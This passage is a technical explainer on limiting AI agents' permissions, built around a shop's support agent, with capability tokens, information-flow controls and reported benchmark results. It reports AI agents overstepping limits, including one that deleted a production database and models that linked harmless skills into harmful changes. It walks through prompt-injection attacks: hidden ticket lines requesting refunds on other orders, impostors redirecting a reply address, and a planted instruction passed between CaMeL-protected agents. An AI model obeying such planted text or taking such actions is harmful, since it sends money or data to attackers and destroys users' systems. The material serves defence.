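Companies faced this problem with employees long before they had agents. Under separation of duty, no single person holds all the permissions needed for a damaging act. For example, an employee who adds suppliers to the payment system can't also approve payments, so a fake supplier gets paid only if two people cooperate. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) cites Kuhn's 1997 work on enforcing this with mutually exclusive roles, where anyone who holds one role can't hold the other.

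*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes two older rules that depend on what someone has already done. Under dynamic separation of duty, a person may hold certain pairs of roles but can't use both in the same session. Under the Chinese Wall policy, a consultant who has opened one bank's files loses access to its competitors' files.

Separation of duty mainly guards against dishonest employees. An agent can combine its permissions harmfully even if the deployer is honest and the model usually behaves well, because text written by a stranger can steer it. The deployer therefore has to consider what the agent reads as well as what it can do.

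### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three properties that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Willison argues that removing any one of them prevents the theft. Without untrusted content, the attacker can't give the agent instructions. Without private data, there is nothing to steal, and without external communication, the agent can't send the data to the attacker.

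An agent can have all three properties with fewer than three tools. Willison's example is GitHub's official MCP server, which could read public issues that anyone can file, read private code repositories, and create pull requests that exposed what it had read. Outside communication covers much more than email. Loading an image can send data out, just as opening a web page could under AgenTRIM's default labels.

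Willison lists demonstrations of this kind of data theft against products from Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and others. The vendors usually fixed the vulnerabilities by blocking the route the data took out. But when a deployer combines tools from different providers, no provider controls the whole system, so the deployer has to check it.

### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this idea into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

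- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three without restarting with an empty context should not run autonomously, and a person or another reliable check has to supervise it. The rule is partly modelled on a 2019 guideline from Chromium, the project behind Google's Chrome browser. *Chromium Docs* (Willison, 2025) quotes the guideline, which tells programmers not to combine untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

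Meta's main example is an email assistant that opens a spam message containing instructions to forward the user's inbox. The developer can remove A by letting the assistant read only messages from trusted senders, B by denying it access to real data, or C by limiting recipients or having a person check each draft. An agent's properties can also change during a session. It might browse the web first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems.

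Willison liked that the rule covers changing state, because the trifecta covers only data theft. But in *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled every combination of two properties "safe". He pointed out that an agent that takes untrusted input and can change state can do harm without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B includes access to every sensitive system. An agent without B can therefore change only things that don't matter, such as files in a sealed test environment. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk" in the diagram.

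The reply answers the objection, but it also shows how easy the rule is to misapply. Suppose the support agent could only read tickets and issue refunds. A manager who took B to mean only private data might count two properties and let the agent run unsupervised. On Ayzenberg's reading, the agent has all three, because the payment service is a sensitive system and the refund permission therefore counts as both B and C. That reading is better, since a stranger might talk the agent into issuing a refund.

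The Rule of Two also covers only prompt injection. One of Meta's acceptable designs is a coding agent that changes production systems but reads only trusted data. Such an agent could still do the kind of damage PocketOS suffered when it lost its database without any attacker. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and describes it as a supplement to least privilege.

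### Drawing the paths

To analyse a grant, the deployer can first label each permission as a source of untrusted text, a source of sensitive data, an action with an outside effect, or more than one of these. The deployer can then draw the paths from what the agent reads to what it can do, and decide how to treat each dangerous path.

The label for untrusted text depends on who could have written the content. In *Agent-Sentry* (2026), an email assistant's contacts and drafts count as trusted because the email program manages them, while messages and attachments count as untrusted because outsiders may have written them. The support agent's permissions could have these labels:

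| Permission | Untrusted text | Sensitive data | Outside effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read tickets | Yes | Yes | No |
| Read orders | Yes, in gift messages | Yes | No |
| Read customer records | Yes, in fields that customers fill in | Yes | No |
| Issue refunds | No | No | Sends money |
| Send email | No | No | Sends data |
| Edit customer accounts | No | No | Changes who can log in and where messages go |

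Six permissions form 15 pairs and 20 triples. Nine of the pairs and 18 of the triples include both something the agent reads and something it does, so a shop that flagged triples on that basis would flag nearly all of them. Thirty permissions would form 4,060 triples. Labelling takes only one set of decisions per permission, and the shop can then use the paths to find the combinations that deserve attention.

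For each dangerous path, the shop can block it with software, split it between separate agents or programs, or have someone supervise it:

| Path | Possible harm | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket → refund | A stranger talks the agent into sending money | Supervise: software confirms the double charge and a person approves large refunds |
| Ticket → another customer's record → email | The agent sends one customer's details to another | Block: the agent can open only the record linked to the ticket |
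| Ticket → change of login email | A stranger takes over an account | Split: a separate program makes the change after the customer logs in |
| Gift message → any action | Text stored by one person affects another person's ticket | Block: the order tool leaves out gift messages |

The shop could also split the refund process between two agents. One would read the ticket and fill in a form with an order number and a complaint type from a fixed list. The other would act on the form without seeing the ticket. The form should have no free-text field, because a summary written there could pass on the stranger's instruction.

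Some policies depend on what the agent has just read. *An Introduction to Google's Approach to AI Agent Security* (Willison, 2025) discusses an example from a Google paper, in which software requires the user's approval for external email after the agent has processed data from a suspicious source. Willison contrasts the paper with a stricter principle from other researchers, that untrusted input must never be able to trigger a consequential action. Every ticket is untrusted, so under the stricter principle the support agent could not issue a refund just because someone requests one in a ticket. The order system's records would have to determine whether a refund is due.

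Tests of real agents suggest that this kind of analysis finds real flaws. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) audited 1,566 paths from the contents of agents' skills to sensitive operations, such as running a command. Testing confirmed harm on 104 of them (6.6%), although the tests never reached about a quarter of the paths. Many paths on a deployer's diagram may therefore not be exploitable. But writing "supervise" next to a path doesn't close it. Of the 104 vulnerabilities, 89 were in agents with configurable approval layers, and 31 of those remained exploitable.

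### A path that a pairwise check misses

Suppose the shop's agent can open only the customer record linked to the ticket and can send replies only to the email address stored in that record. It can update this reply address but not the customer's login email. An impostor who writes in about Anna's order learns nothing, because the reply goes to Anna.

The shop then checks three of the permissions in pairs:

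- With "read customer records" and "send email", the agent can send Anna's details only to Anna.
- With "read customer records" and "edit customer accounts", it can see and change Anna's record but can't send it anywhere.
- With "edit customer accounts" and "send email", a reply could go to the wrong address, but it wouldn't contain Anna's record.

With all three permissions, the agent could update Anna's reply address at the impostor's request and then send her details to the new address. Every step would follow the shop's rules. Granting "read customer records" and "send email" together was acceptable only because the stored address was correct, and the permission to edit accounts removes that protection. The shop could require confirmation from the old address before an address change takes effect.

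### Forbidding combinations of actions

In Muruaga's system, software outside the model records which kinds of action the agent has taken in a session and refuses any action that would complete a forbidden combination. AgentCap, a capability system, also has rules against holding risky pairs of capabilities.

A rule might forbid an agent from both reading confidential documents and sending external email. Muruaga also forbids longer sequences, such as reading data, writing it elsewhere and then sending it internally, even if every pair of those actions is allowed. In Anna's case, the shop could forbid the sequence of updating an address, opening the record and then sending an email. It would need another rule for when the agent opens the record before updating the address, because the system checks these longer sequences in order.

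Muruaga proves that a list of forbidden pairs of actions prevents every outcome the deployer wants to avoid if each outcome requires both actions in at least one pair on the list. Once the agent has taken one action in that pair, the software refuses the other, so the agent cannot produce the outcome. The proof also assumes that the software checks actions one at a time and that the list stays the same throughout the session.

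The hardest assumption to meet is that the list is complete. Muruaga tested the software on 544 data-theft cases from InjecAgent, a public set of simulated attacks, treating the model as if it had already obeyed the attacker. Every theft would have succeeded without the software, and none succeeded with the full list. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list, 39.9% succeeded.

Muruaga's procedure for writing the list has four steps:

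1. Sort the tools into kinds of action.
2. List the outcomes to prevent.
3. Find the shortest sequence of actions that produces each outcome, and forbid it.
4. Calculate the share of outcomes that the list covers.

For AgentDojo's office tasks, four attacks that deleted files succeeded because the list didn't forbid reading followed by deleting. The list still scored 100% for coverage because the score counts only the outcomes someone thought of.

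Forbidding combinations of permissions is also a poor defence when a single ordinary action does the harm. In InjecAgent's "direct harm" cases, 60.4% of attacks still succeeded. The shop has this problem with undeserved refunds, because a rule against issuing a refund after reading a ticket would also block deserved ones.

Even restrictions that work can keep an agent from finishing its tasks. In AgentDojo, Muruaga's full system reduced the share of tasks completed by 13.9 percentage points when it refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve those actions. The system also keeps no history between sessions, so an attacker could avoid the rules by spreading the steps over two tickets.

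### Following the data

Software can restrict where particular data may go instead of forbidding actions. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) recommends marking sensitive data when the agent reads it and blocking any tool call that would send it to an unauthorised destination.

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, give each piece of data a "budget", which is the set of destinations it may still reach. When a tool t uses inputs x₁ to xₖ to produce an output y, the output's budget is

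B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ)

where Pass(t) is a limit set for the tool itself. The output may go only where the tool's limit and every input's budget allow. Data can lose destinations as it passes through tools, but it can't gain any.

Suppose Anna's record may go only to a staff member's screen or to Anna, while the carrier's delivery times may go to anyone. A reply that uses both has the same limits as the record. If the agent addresses it to Bob, a program between the agent and its tools blocks the email. Summarising the record first doesn't get round the block, because the same limits apply to the summary. Jiang and colleagues use the term "permission laundering" for trying to get round a restriction through steps like this.

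For the shop, this is more precise than forbidding the agent to read records and send email in the same session, because Anna can still get her reply. But it wouldn't necessarily stop the impostor. If the budget allows email to "the address on Anna's account", it also allows email to the changed address.

The software also can't determine which parts of the model's context influenced a reply, so it treats every part as an influence. Once the agent has read Anna's record, everything it writes in that session is subject to the record's restrictions. This caused false alarms in 45% of a set of difficult but harmless tasks, and starting a new session for each task reduced them to 20%. The shop would therefore want a new session for every ticket, although that would erase the history that Muruaga's system needs.

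Jiang and colleagues tested ChainCaps with five models on 82 tasks chosen to bring out dangerous combinations. It reduced the attack success rate from 25.2–67.8%, depending on the model, to 0–4.8%. The agents still completed 96–100% of the harmless tasks. The remaining failures included cases where data moved through scripts or shell commands that ChainCaps couldn't fully observe.

These results depend on accurate manifests, the files that record what each tool reads and where its output may go. In a separate test, manifests written by experts blocked every attack, and those written with a checklist blocked 90.9%. Naive manifests blocked only 27.3% and also stopped half the harmless tasks.

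### How small labelling errors add up

Karunanithi (2026), in *Per-Attack Blocking Hides Catalog Vulnerability*, shows that a high blocking rate can be misleading. Suppose an agent has M sources of confidential data, and each has a probability p of a wrong label that lets its data out. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one open path is

1 − (1 − p)ᴹ

With the support agent's three sources of sensitive data and an error rate of 8%, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.92³, or about 22%. With 60 sources, it is over 99%. In both cases, the labels would block 92% of attacks on average if the attacks were spread evenly over the sources, but an attacker needs only one open path.

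In practice, errors are correlated. When Karunanithi had 15 models write manifests, a model that gave one source too much freedom tended to do the same for others. Accounting for this correlation reduced the estimate for 60 sources from 99% to about 35%. Karunanithi also had the models label 114 real tools from four MCP servers. The resulting manifests blocked 89% of attacks, but nine of the 15 models left at least one path open.

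Without a clear policy, the three frontier models were too permissive in 27 of 57 decisions about sensitive sources. When Karunanithi gave them the exact rule for each kind of data, they were never too permissive. The shop could therefore use a model to draft its labels, but its managers should first write down who may receive each kind of data.

### Skills that are harmless alone

A dangerous combination of permissions matters more if models use it harmfully without an attacker's instructions. Xie, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, using skills that look harmless when reviewed separately. In 150 cases, one skill could find a target, such as a device, and another could act on it. Across nine models, agents with both skills made a harmful change in 33.6% of runs, even though their instructions didn't tell them to link the skills harmfully.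 The rate was 0% with only the first skill and 1.4% with only the second.

The scoring exaggerates this contrast because a run counts as harmful only if the agent finds a target and then acts on that same target, which it can hardly do with a single skill. The differences between models are more informative. Claude Opus 4.5 never completed the harmful path under neutral instructions, while DeepSeek-V4 did so 91.5% of the time. Explicitly telling the models to use both skills raised the average only to 35.9%, so most of the harmful runs didn't depend on that instruction.

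Xie and colleagues also studied whether favourable output from one skill affects a model's later decisions. They gave five models 401 opportunities each to install something harmful. The models did so 1.1% of the time when asked directly and 83.9% of the time after a security-review skill endorsed it. This is a fairer comparison because the harmful installation was possible in both conditions. In another test, models approved 15.7% of risky requests when given unrelated background text and 34.0% when given favourable but non-binding advice from a skill.

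The shop should therefore label tools whose results can make an action seem safe, as well as tools that supply strangers' text. A fraud checker's "low risk" result contains no private data or instructions, but it could lead the agent to issue a refund. If customers can influence the score, the shop should treat the checker's output as untrusted.

### Reach through other agents

Suppose the shop assigns tickets to a support agent and refunds to a finance agent. Separation of duty works for employees because two people would have to cooperate to commit fraud. Splitting the work between two agents gives less protection if one can steer the other.

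Parisel's theory of "least autonomy" accounts for this by counting the permissions an agent can reach through other agents. One agent can influence another if it can write something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. Parisel treats every message channel as two-way because a reply can also carry instructions. An agent's "effective autonomy" is everything it can do itself, plus everything that the agents it can influence, directly or indirectly, can do.

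An agent can also approve someone else's access to data it can't read itself. Parisel flags two agents if one approves the other's access and either can influence the other. In the shop, the finance agent might approve refunds using the support agent's summary of each ticket. A stranger could then influence the finance agent through a ticket, without messaging it directly. Parisel reports a separation-of-duty problem if an agent can approve its own access.

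The analysis leaves out links that seem minor. It scores the distance between two resources as

d = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

where D is the depth in the organisation's hierarchy of the smallest unit that contains both, and F is between 1 and 2 depending on sensitivity. In Parisel's example, Finance and Engineering both belong to Operations, which has depth 1. With F at 1.75, the distance is 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.22. Resources that have only the whole company in common score 0.875. A link between two agents counts if the largest relevant distance between their permissions reaches a threshold chosen by the organisation.

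This scoring could hide the shop's problem. The shop's support and finance systems may be close together in the hierarchy, so the link between the two agents could fall below the threshold. The scoring also puts zero distance between reading a database and deleting it, a limitation Parisel acknowledges. Parisel illustrates the theory with an invented company and doesn't test it on working agents. A small deployer could set the threshold to zero and examine every link.

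*OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) checks such links while the agents run. In its example, an accounting agent reads payroll data, a finance agent includes it in a budget report, and a sales agent sends the report to a customer. Each step looks ordinary, so *OpenAgentFlow* sends every agent's actions through one checkpoint with a shared record of the session. On 1,220 test cases derived from AgentDojo, the checkpoint caught 96.59% of unsafe actions and wrongly interfered with 1.96% of safe ones. It can't check actions that bypass it, and it can trace data only through the tools it observes.

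The number of possible combinations grows quickly as a company adds agents. Ten agents with six permissions each have 60 permissions between them, which form 34,220 combinations of three. Xie and colleagues use the same kind of formula as Karunanithi to estimate the risk from many paths. If 1,000 paths each had a 0.1% chance of causing harm, the chance that at least one did would be about 63%. They present the formula as an approximation, and it would overstate the risk if many paths depended on the same few errors.

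Parisel's method compares agents two at a time and needs at most n(n − 1)m² comparisons for n agents with m actions each, or 3,240 for the ten agents. A computer can make these comparisons almost instantly, but people still have to find out which agents can write to which shared files and queues, and update the diagram whenever someone adds an agent.

### Agents that need all three properties

Many useful agents need all three parts of the trifecta. *ASTELD* (2026) discusses OpenClaw, a personal agent that can reach private files, read web pages and emails, and act on outside services. It is designed to combine these abilities, and removing any of them would make it much less useful. Meta also concedes that some sought-after agents don't fit the Rule of Two, such as background agents for which asking a person to approve actions is disruptive or ineffective.

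The support agent has the same problem because it reads strangers' tickets, needs their order details and has to reply. Under the Rule of Two, someone would have to supervise it. If that meant checking every reply, the shop would save much less work.

The rule treats each property as either present or absent, but the shop can make the agent safer while keeping all three. Meta counts limiting email to trusted recipients as a way of removing C, but the support agent replies to the same strangers whose tickets the shop doesn't trust. Those replies are acceptable if each person receives only their own information, so the shop has to control what data the agent sends to each person, not just whether it can send email.

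Some paths to misuse will remain open. If the shop lets the agent offer small goodwill refunds, it can't use order records to confirm that a customer deserves one, so a persuasive stranger will sometimes get money. The shop could have the payment software cap these refunds at £100 a day and accept that it may lose that much.

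## How do capability systems hold an agent to what was justified?

The £100 daily cap on goodwill refunds works because the payment software enforces it, regardless of what a customer persuades the agent to do. The shop's other limits need to be enforced the same way. If the managers write that the agent may refund double charges, a program outside the model must refuse every other refund. Capability systems do this by requiring a specific right for each operation, instead of trusting the agent because of who it is. In recent tests, systems based on this idea or a similar one cut the success rate of planted instructions to between 0% and 9%. Those results depend on policies that a person or a model had to get right beforehand.

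### Access lists and capability tokens

An access list records who may do what. When the support agent asks for a refund, the payment service checks that the request comes from the agent and that the agent's entry on the list includes refunds. A capability token carries the right itself, so the service instead checks that the token is genuine and covers this refund.

*Early Capability Architectures*, a history of the idea, credits Dennis and Van Horn of MIT with introducing the word "capability" in 1966. They used capabilities to name and protect things in a supervisor program they were designing for computers that ran many people's work at once. Miller later extended this into the object-capability model, where a program can affect only the things it holds references to. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, traces the "principle of least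 authority" to Miller's work. Under this principle, deployers should minimise everything a program could bring about, not only the permissions on its list.

Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that access-list systems and capability systems are fundamentally different, not just the same table sorted by resource or by holder. The difference matters most when a program acts on someone else's behalf.

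### The confused deputy

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy described how a compiler destroyed billing records at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to that directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's permission.

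Hardy considered the obvious repairs and found problems with each. The compiler could refuse to write users' output to its own directory, but some users might have a legitimate reason to put files there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but then someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. Tymshare let the compiler state whether it was using the user's authority or its own, but soon found that some programs needed more than two kinds of authority. When Hardy last wrote down the rules for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

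The compiler was a "confused deputy" because it had authority from two sources and no way to keep them apart. With capabilities, the user would give the compiler a token for the output file, and the compiler would use it to write the output. A user with no right to the billing file would have no token for it. Since the token both identifies the file and grants the right to write to it, the compiler can't combine a file name from one source with permission from another.

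### A refund for the wrong order

The support agent is in the same position as the compiler. Its authority comes from the shop, but it learns from the tickets which orders to act on. Suppose it has a credential that can refund any order. A customer complains about a double charge on order 4471 and hides an instruction in the ticket to refund order 5120 too, a £600 coat that a friend bought. If the agent obeys, the payment service receives a valid credential and sends the money.

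With capability tokens, the same ticket could go like this:

1. A program that the shop trusts finds the order linked to the ticket and checks with the order system that the customer paid twice.
2. The program issues a token that allows one refund on order 4471, up to £18.
3. The agent sends its refund request with the token.
4. The payment service checks the token and pays.

The hidden line may deceive the model as easily as before, but the refund fails because the agent has no token for order 5120.

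The trusted program has to choose the order itself. If it issued a token for whichever order the agent named, it would become a confused deputy too, because the order number would come from the ticket and the right to refund it from the program. This problem is hard to avoid with language models, which refer to files and orders by name. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) acknowledge in *Authority Is Not a String* that their system, CapScope, is not a true object-capability system, because the model names a resource and separate software checks the name against a list of permissions.

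A token also has to be narrow in scope. The Railway token that PocketOS's agent found carried its own right to act, much like a capability token, but that right covered the whole account.

### Why authority cannot grow along a chain

Suppose the support agent passes its refund token to a finance agent. Under the rule of attenuation, the finance agent may receive the same rights or fewer, but never more. Let R₀ be the set of operations that the original token allows, and Rₖ the set allowed after k hand-offs. The rule is

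Rₖ₊₁ ⊆ Rₖ

It follows by induction that Rₖ ⊆ R₀ however long the chain gets. This is true before any hand-off, since R₀ ⊆ R₀. If it is true after k hand-offs, then Rₖ₊₁ ⊆ Rₖ ⊆ R₀, so it is also true after k + 1. The shop therefore only has to justify the original token, because no later holder can use it to do more.

The proof covers only the rights that agents pass along the chain. The finance agent may have other tokens, and the support agent could persuade it to use them. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes a stricter rule, under which an agent may use only the rights that everyone in the chain has. A powerful agent working for a weak one could then do only what the weak one could. If the shop counted the customer as the start of the chain, this would amount to the rule of thumb that David C passed on.

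Bouras and colleagues tested how much it helps to give each agent its own permissions. In CapScope, a language model receives the user's request and the names of the project's files, but not their contents, and proposes a limit: the broadest permissions the task could require. Software freezes this limit before any agent reads the project. When the main agent delegates work, the software gives the helper only the requested permissions that fall within the limit.

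The researchers had a team of agents repair five small Python programs. One agent coordinated the work, one ran the tests, one edited the code and one checked the result. They planted instructions in places such as documentation, code comments and test output, and ran each arrangement 75 times:

| Permissions | Planted action carried out | Repairs completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 | 72 | 145 seconds |
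| One fixed policy against familiar dangers | 46 | 70 | 140 seconds |
| One policy written for each task | 33 | 68 | 194 seconds |
| Separate permissions for each agent (CapScope) | 3 | 68 | 316 seconds |

A policy for the whole task must allow edits because the repair requires them, so every agent can edit. Under CapScope, the agent that runs the tests may read a planted instruction in their output, but it can't change the code. The model still tried to carry out the planted action in 34 of the 75 CapScope runs, so the improvement came from the restrictions, not a more careful model. Repeated attempts at blocked actions probably took up much of the extra time. The experiment used one model and very small projects, but a drop from 33 to 3 is hard to attribute to chance.

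### Macaroons and CAPMAS

With ordinary OAuth tokens, an agent that wants to pass on a weaker token has to ask the issuer for one. A macaroon is a token that its holder can weaken without contacting the issuer, by adding conditions. It relies on HMAC, a function that combines a key with a piece of text to produce a signature. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the signature to the key. A macaroon for the double charge might be built like this:

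s₀ = HMAC(secret, "token 93")
s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "refunds only")
s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "order 4471")
s₃ = HMAC(s₂, "at most £18")

The support agent passes on the list of conditions and the last signature, s₃. The finance agent can add another condition by using s₃ as the key for a new signature. It would need s₂ to remove the £18 limit, and it can't work out s₂ from s₃. The issuer knows the secret, so it can recompute the whole chain and detect any missing or altered condition.

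*CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) uses macaroons to delegate work between agents. A central service issues the original token, and each agent adds conditions before passing it on. Adding a condition was about 30 times as fast as exchanging an OAuth token. This would hardly matter to the shop, though, because a complete request in the paper's demonstration took 10.8 seconds on average, and the language model accounted for about 10 of them.

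The way CAPMAS chooses the permissions in the original token matters more. A small model compares the user's request with a description of every available operation and selects up to ten that are closest in meaning. With 3,176 operations to choose from, it took less than 20 milliseconds and found everything the task needed in 92.3% of requests. Veski and colleagues call this a "perfect bundle", but it is not an exact match, because 73.8% of the permissions granted were unnecessary. They also varied the maximum on a set of 1,217 operations:

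| Maximum permissions | Requests with everything they needed | Granted permissions that were unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.7% | 40.2% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 75.6% |
| 20 | 93.9% | 86.9% |
| 60 | 96.9% | 95.4% |

No request needed more than three permissions, so a grant of ten always includes at least seven that the task doesn't need. CAPMAS reliably keeps agents within the original grant, but most of that grant is unjustified. Veski and colleagues expect agents to narrow the grant further as they delegate, but that again relies on language models' judgement. CAPMAS is still a large improvement for a company that would otherwise give agents all of a user's permissions. The shop is considering only six permissions, so a maximum of ten wouldn't exclude any of them.

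### Progent's rules for tool calls

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts a list of rules between the agent and its tools instead of issuing tokens. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments. The shop could allow the refund tool only when the order is 4471 and the amount is at most £18. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

A language model writes the first rules from the user's task and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email. At first the agent needs only to find that email, but the list might tell it to post a summary on Slack, and then it needs a rule for Slack. A planted instruction could try to get a new rule in the same way. Progent therefore uses an SMT solver, a program that can determine whether one set of logical conditions implies another. If A(P) is the set of calls that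 the rules P allow, new rules P′ take effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Any other change needs approval. This is attenuation over time: between approvals, the agent's options can only shrink.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o as the agent. Progent reduced the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another, ASB. In these tests, the software approved every expansion automatically, to represent a careless user. The results therefore show mainly that the model wrote good rules, and provide little evidence about the guarantee against unapproved expansion. The initial rules alone had already reduced the success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, no attacks succeeded.

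*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent for depending on correct and complete policies, and warns that planted text could lead to looser rules. The solver detects any loosening, but it can't determine whether the approver should accept it. Progent also assumes that the user's request is honest so, as with PAuth, the shop couldn't use a customer's ticket as the task.

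### Tokens for each call in AgentCap

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) combines rules with tokens. Whenever an agent proposes a tool call, a policy engine checks seven conditions, including whether the agent has completed any required earlier steps. If the call meets all seven, the engine signs a short-lived token for that agent, session and action. A separate gateway checks the token before forwarding the call.

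One of the checks addresses the confused deputy directly. The policy can mark an argument, such as the recipient of a payment, as protected, and the engine then rejects any value for it that comes only from untrusted text. This would block the refund on order 5120. It would also block the legitimate refund on order 4471 if that number appeared only in the customer's message, so the shop would need to get it from a trusted source, such as the customer's login.

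AgentCap reduced successful attacks on both models and both benchmarks:

| Benchmark and model | Without AgentCap | With AgentCap |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0.00% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0.00% |

The share of ordinary tasks completed fell by 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points. Some attacks on GPT-4o succeeded because the policy hadn't protected an argument or had left an untrusted field unlabelled. GPT-5.4 ran under the same policies on each benchmark, so its zeros don't show that the policies had no gaps.

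Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also ran Progent on AgentDojo. GPT-4o completed 78.35% of ordinary tasks with AgentCap and 68.04% with Progent, whose generated rules often blocked legitimate arguments that the model hadn't anticipated. But the researchers had written AgentCap's policies beforehand, using the benchmark's tools and task descriptions, while Progent generated its rules during each task. The gap may be due more to the careful policies than to differences between the two designs.

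In AgentCap, an agent that passes on a token can reduce how often and for how long the recipient may use it, but can't change the action or the resource. The shop's agent therefore couldn't narrow a general refund token to a single order, though it could with a macaroon.

AgentCap also gives each agent a trust score, which starts at 0.8 and falls by 30% after every refused call. In the sample banking policy, an agent needs a score of at least 0.8 to send money. One refusal lowers the score to 0.56, and at the default recovery rate the agent would need 79 normal calls to get back to 0.8. If the shop used these settings and kept the score between tickets, a single malicious ticket could stop refunds for many other customers.

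### CaMeL and what came after it

CaMeL, a design from 2025, separates the agent's plan from the data it handles. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it uses two language models. One sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program that sets which tools the agent may call and in what order. The other reads untrusted text but has no access to privileged tools. If a customer reports a double charge, the program might extract the order number from the ticket, look up the charges, refund the second one and send a reply. A hidden line in the ticket could change the extracted number but couldn't add a step. CaMeL also tracks where each value came from, so a policy could block a refund when the order belongs to someone else.

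In its original tests on AgentDojo, CaMeL was much more secure than defences that hid unneeded tools or marked untrusted text, with a relatively small drop in the number of tasks completed. However, it was designed for a single agent, and Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that its protection can fail when several agents work together.

The researchers built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. One agent fetched the records from a database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email the records to an outsider. The coordinating agent's planning model never received this instruction, but its program put the summary, which carried the instruction, into a message to the notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole message as its user's request, and its planning model added the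 email to its plan.

No agent gained permissions in this attack, because the notification agent had always been allowed to send email. Attenuation would have helped only if the coordinating agent had passed on a narrower permission, such as a token to send one Slack message to Julie.

Peters-Gill and colleagues' solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data between agents separately, so the receiving agent's planning model receives only the instructions. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The weakness therefore made little difference on the benchmark, but an attacker who knew about it could target it. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, though the drop was modest for the strongest models.

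### Bad grants, bad combinations and unguarded routes

A token enforces the permissions it grants, whether or not they were justified. In two of CapScope's failed repairs, the model that set the initial limit had left out permission to edit the code, so the software blocked the correct fix. Some of the successful attacks used permissions broader than the subtask required. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao likewise write that AgentCap can't compensate for an over-permissive policy.

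Valid tokens can also be harmful together, so AgentCap includes a tool that checks for dangerous combinations before deployment. For a customer-service policy with eight capabilities, the tool checked all 28 pairs and found none that allowed both access to sensitive data and external communication. It also found that the agent could never get permission to delete a customer, because two of the policy's rules conflicted. But checking pairs can miss harm that requires three permissions, as with Anna's reply address.

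Enforcement also fails if the agent can reach a resource without passing the check. Zhang (2026) cautions in *Agent libOS* that a refusal proves only that the software blocked one action, and the agent may have had another way to get the same effect. In CapScope, for example, an agent that may run tests also runs whatever code the project's tests contain, and it can use permitted search commands to read files outside its assigned folders. In one of its two modes, Progent doesn't cover tools built into the agent.

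An administrator's token accidentally left on the agent's computer would be the same kind of gap. The shop should therefore keep the payment credential on a machine the agent can't log in to, and set the payment service to accept requests only from the program that checks the tokens.

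## When should a permission be granted only at the moment of need?

The program that checks the shop's refund tokens can also limit how long the agent is able to issue refunds. It could issue a just-in-time grant, which gives the agent a permission for a specific action and ends afterwards, instead of a standing permission, which the agent holds all the time. Just-in-time grants suit permissions that the agent needs only occasionally and that could do real damage, as long as customers can tolerate the wait. They do less to stop an agent that a stranger has already misled, because that agent can ask for access when it shouldn't.

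Operating systems have long granted permissions at the moment of need. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) gives the example of sudo, a Unix command that lets an ordinary user borrow greater privileges for a particular task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly advises developers to tie an agent's permissions to its current task rather than to its lasting identity, and deployers to decide which actions require fresh authorisation.

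### How the shop would grant one refund

For the £18 double charge on order 4471, a just-in-time grant could work like this:

1. The agent's software proves to an issuer, a program the shop runs, that it is the support agent.
2. The agent proposes an exact action: refund £18 on order 4471.
3. The issuer confirms the double charge with the order system and checks the amount against the shop's rules. For a large refund, it asks a person.
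4. If the refund passes, the issuer creates a credential that works for this refund only, once, within the next 30 seconds.
5. The payment service checks the credential and sends the money. The credential then stops working. If the agent never uses it, it expires.

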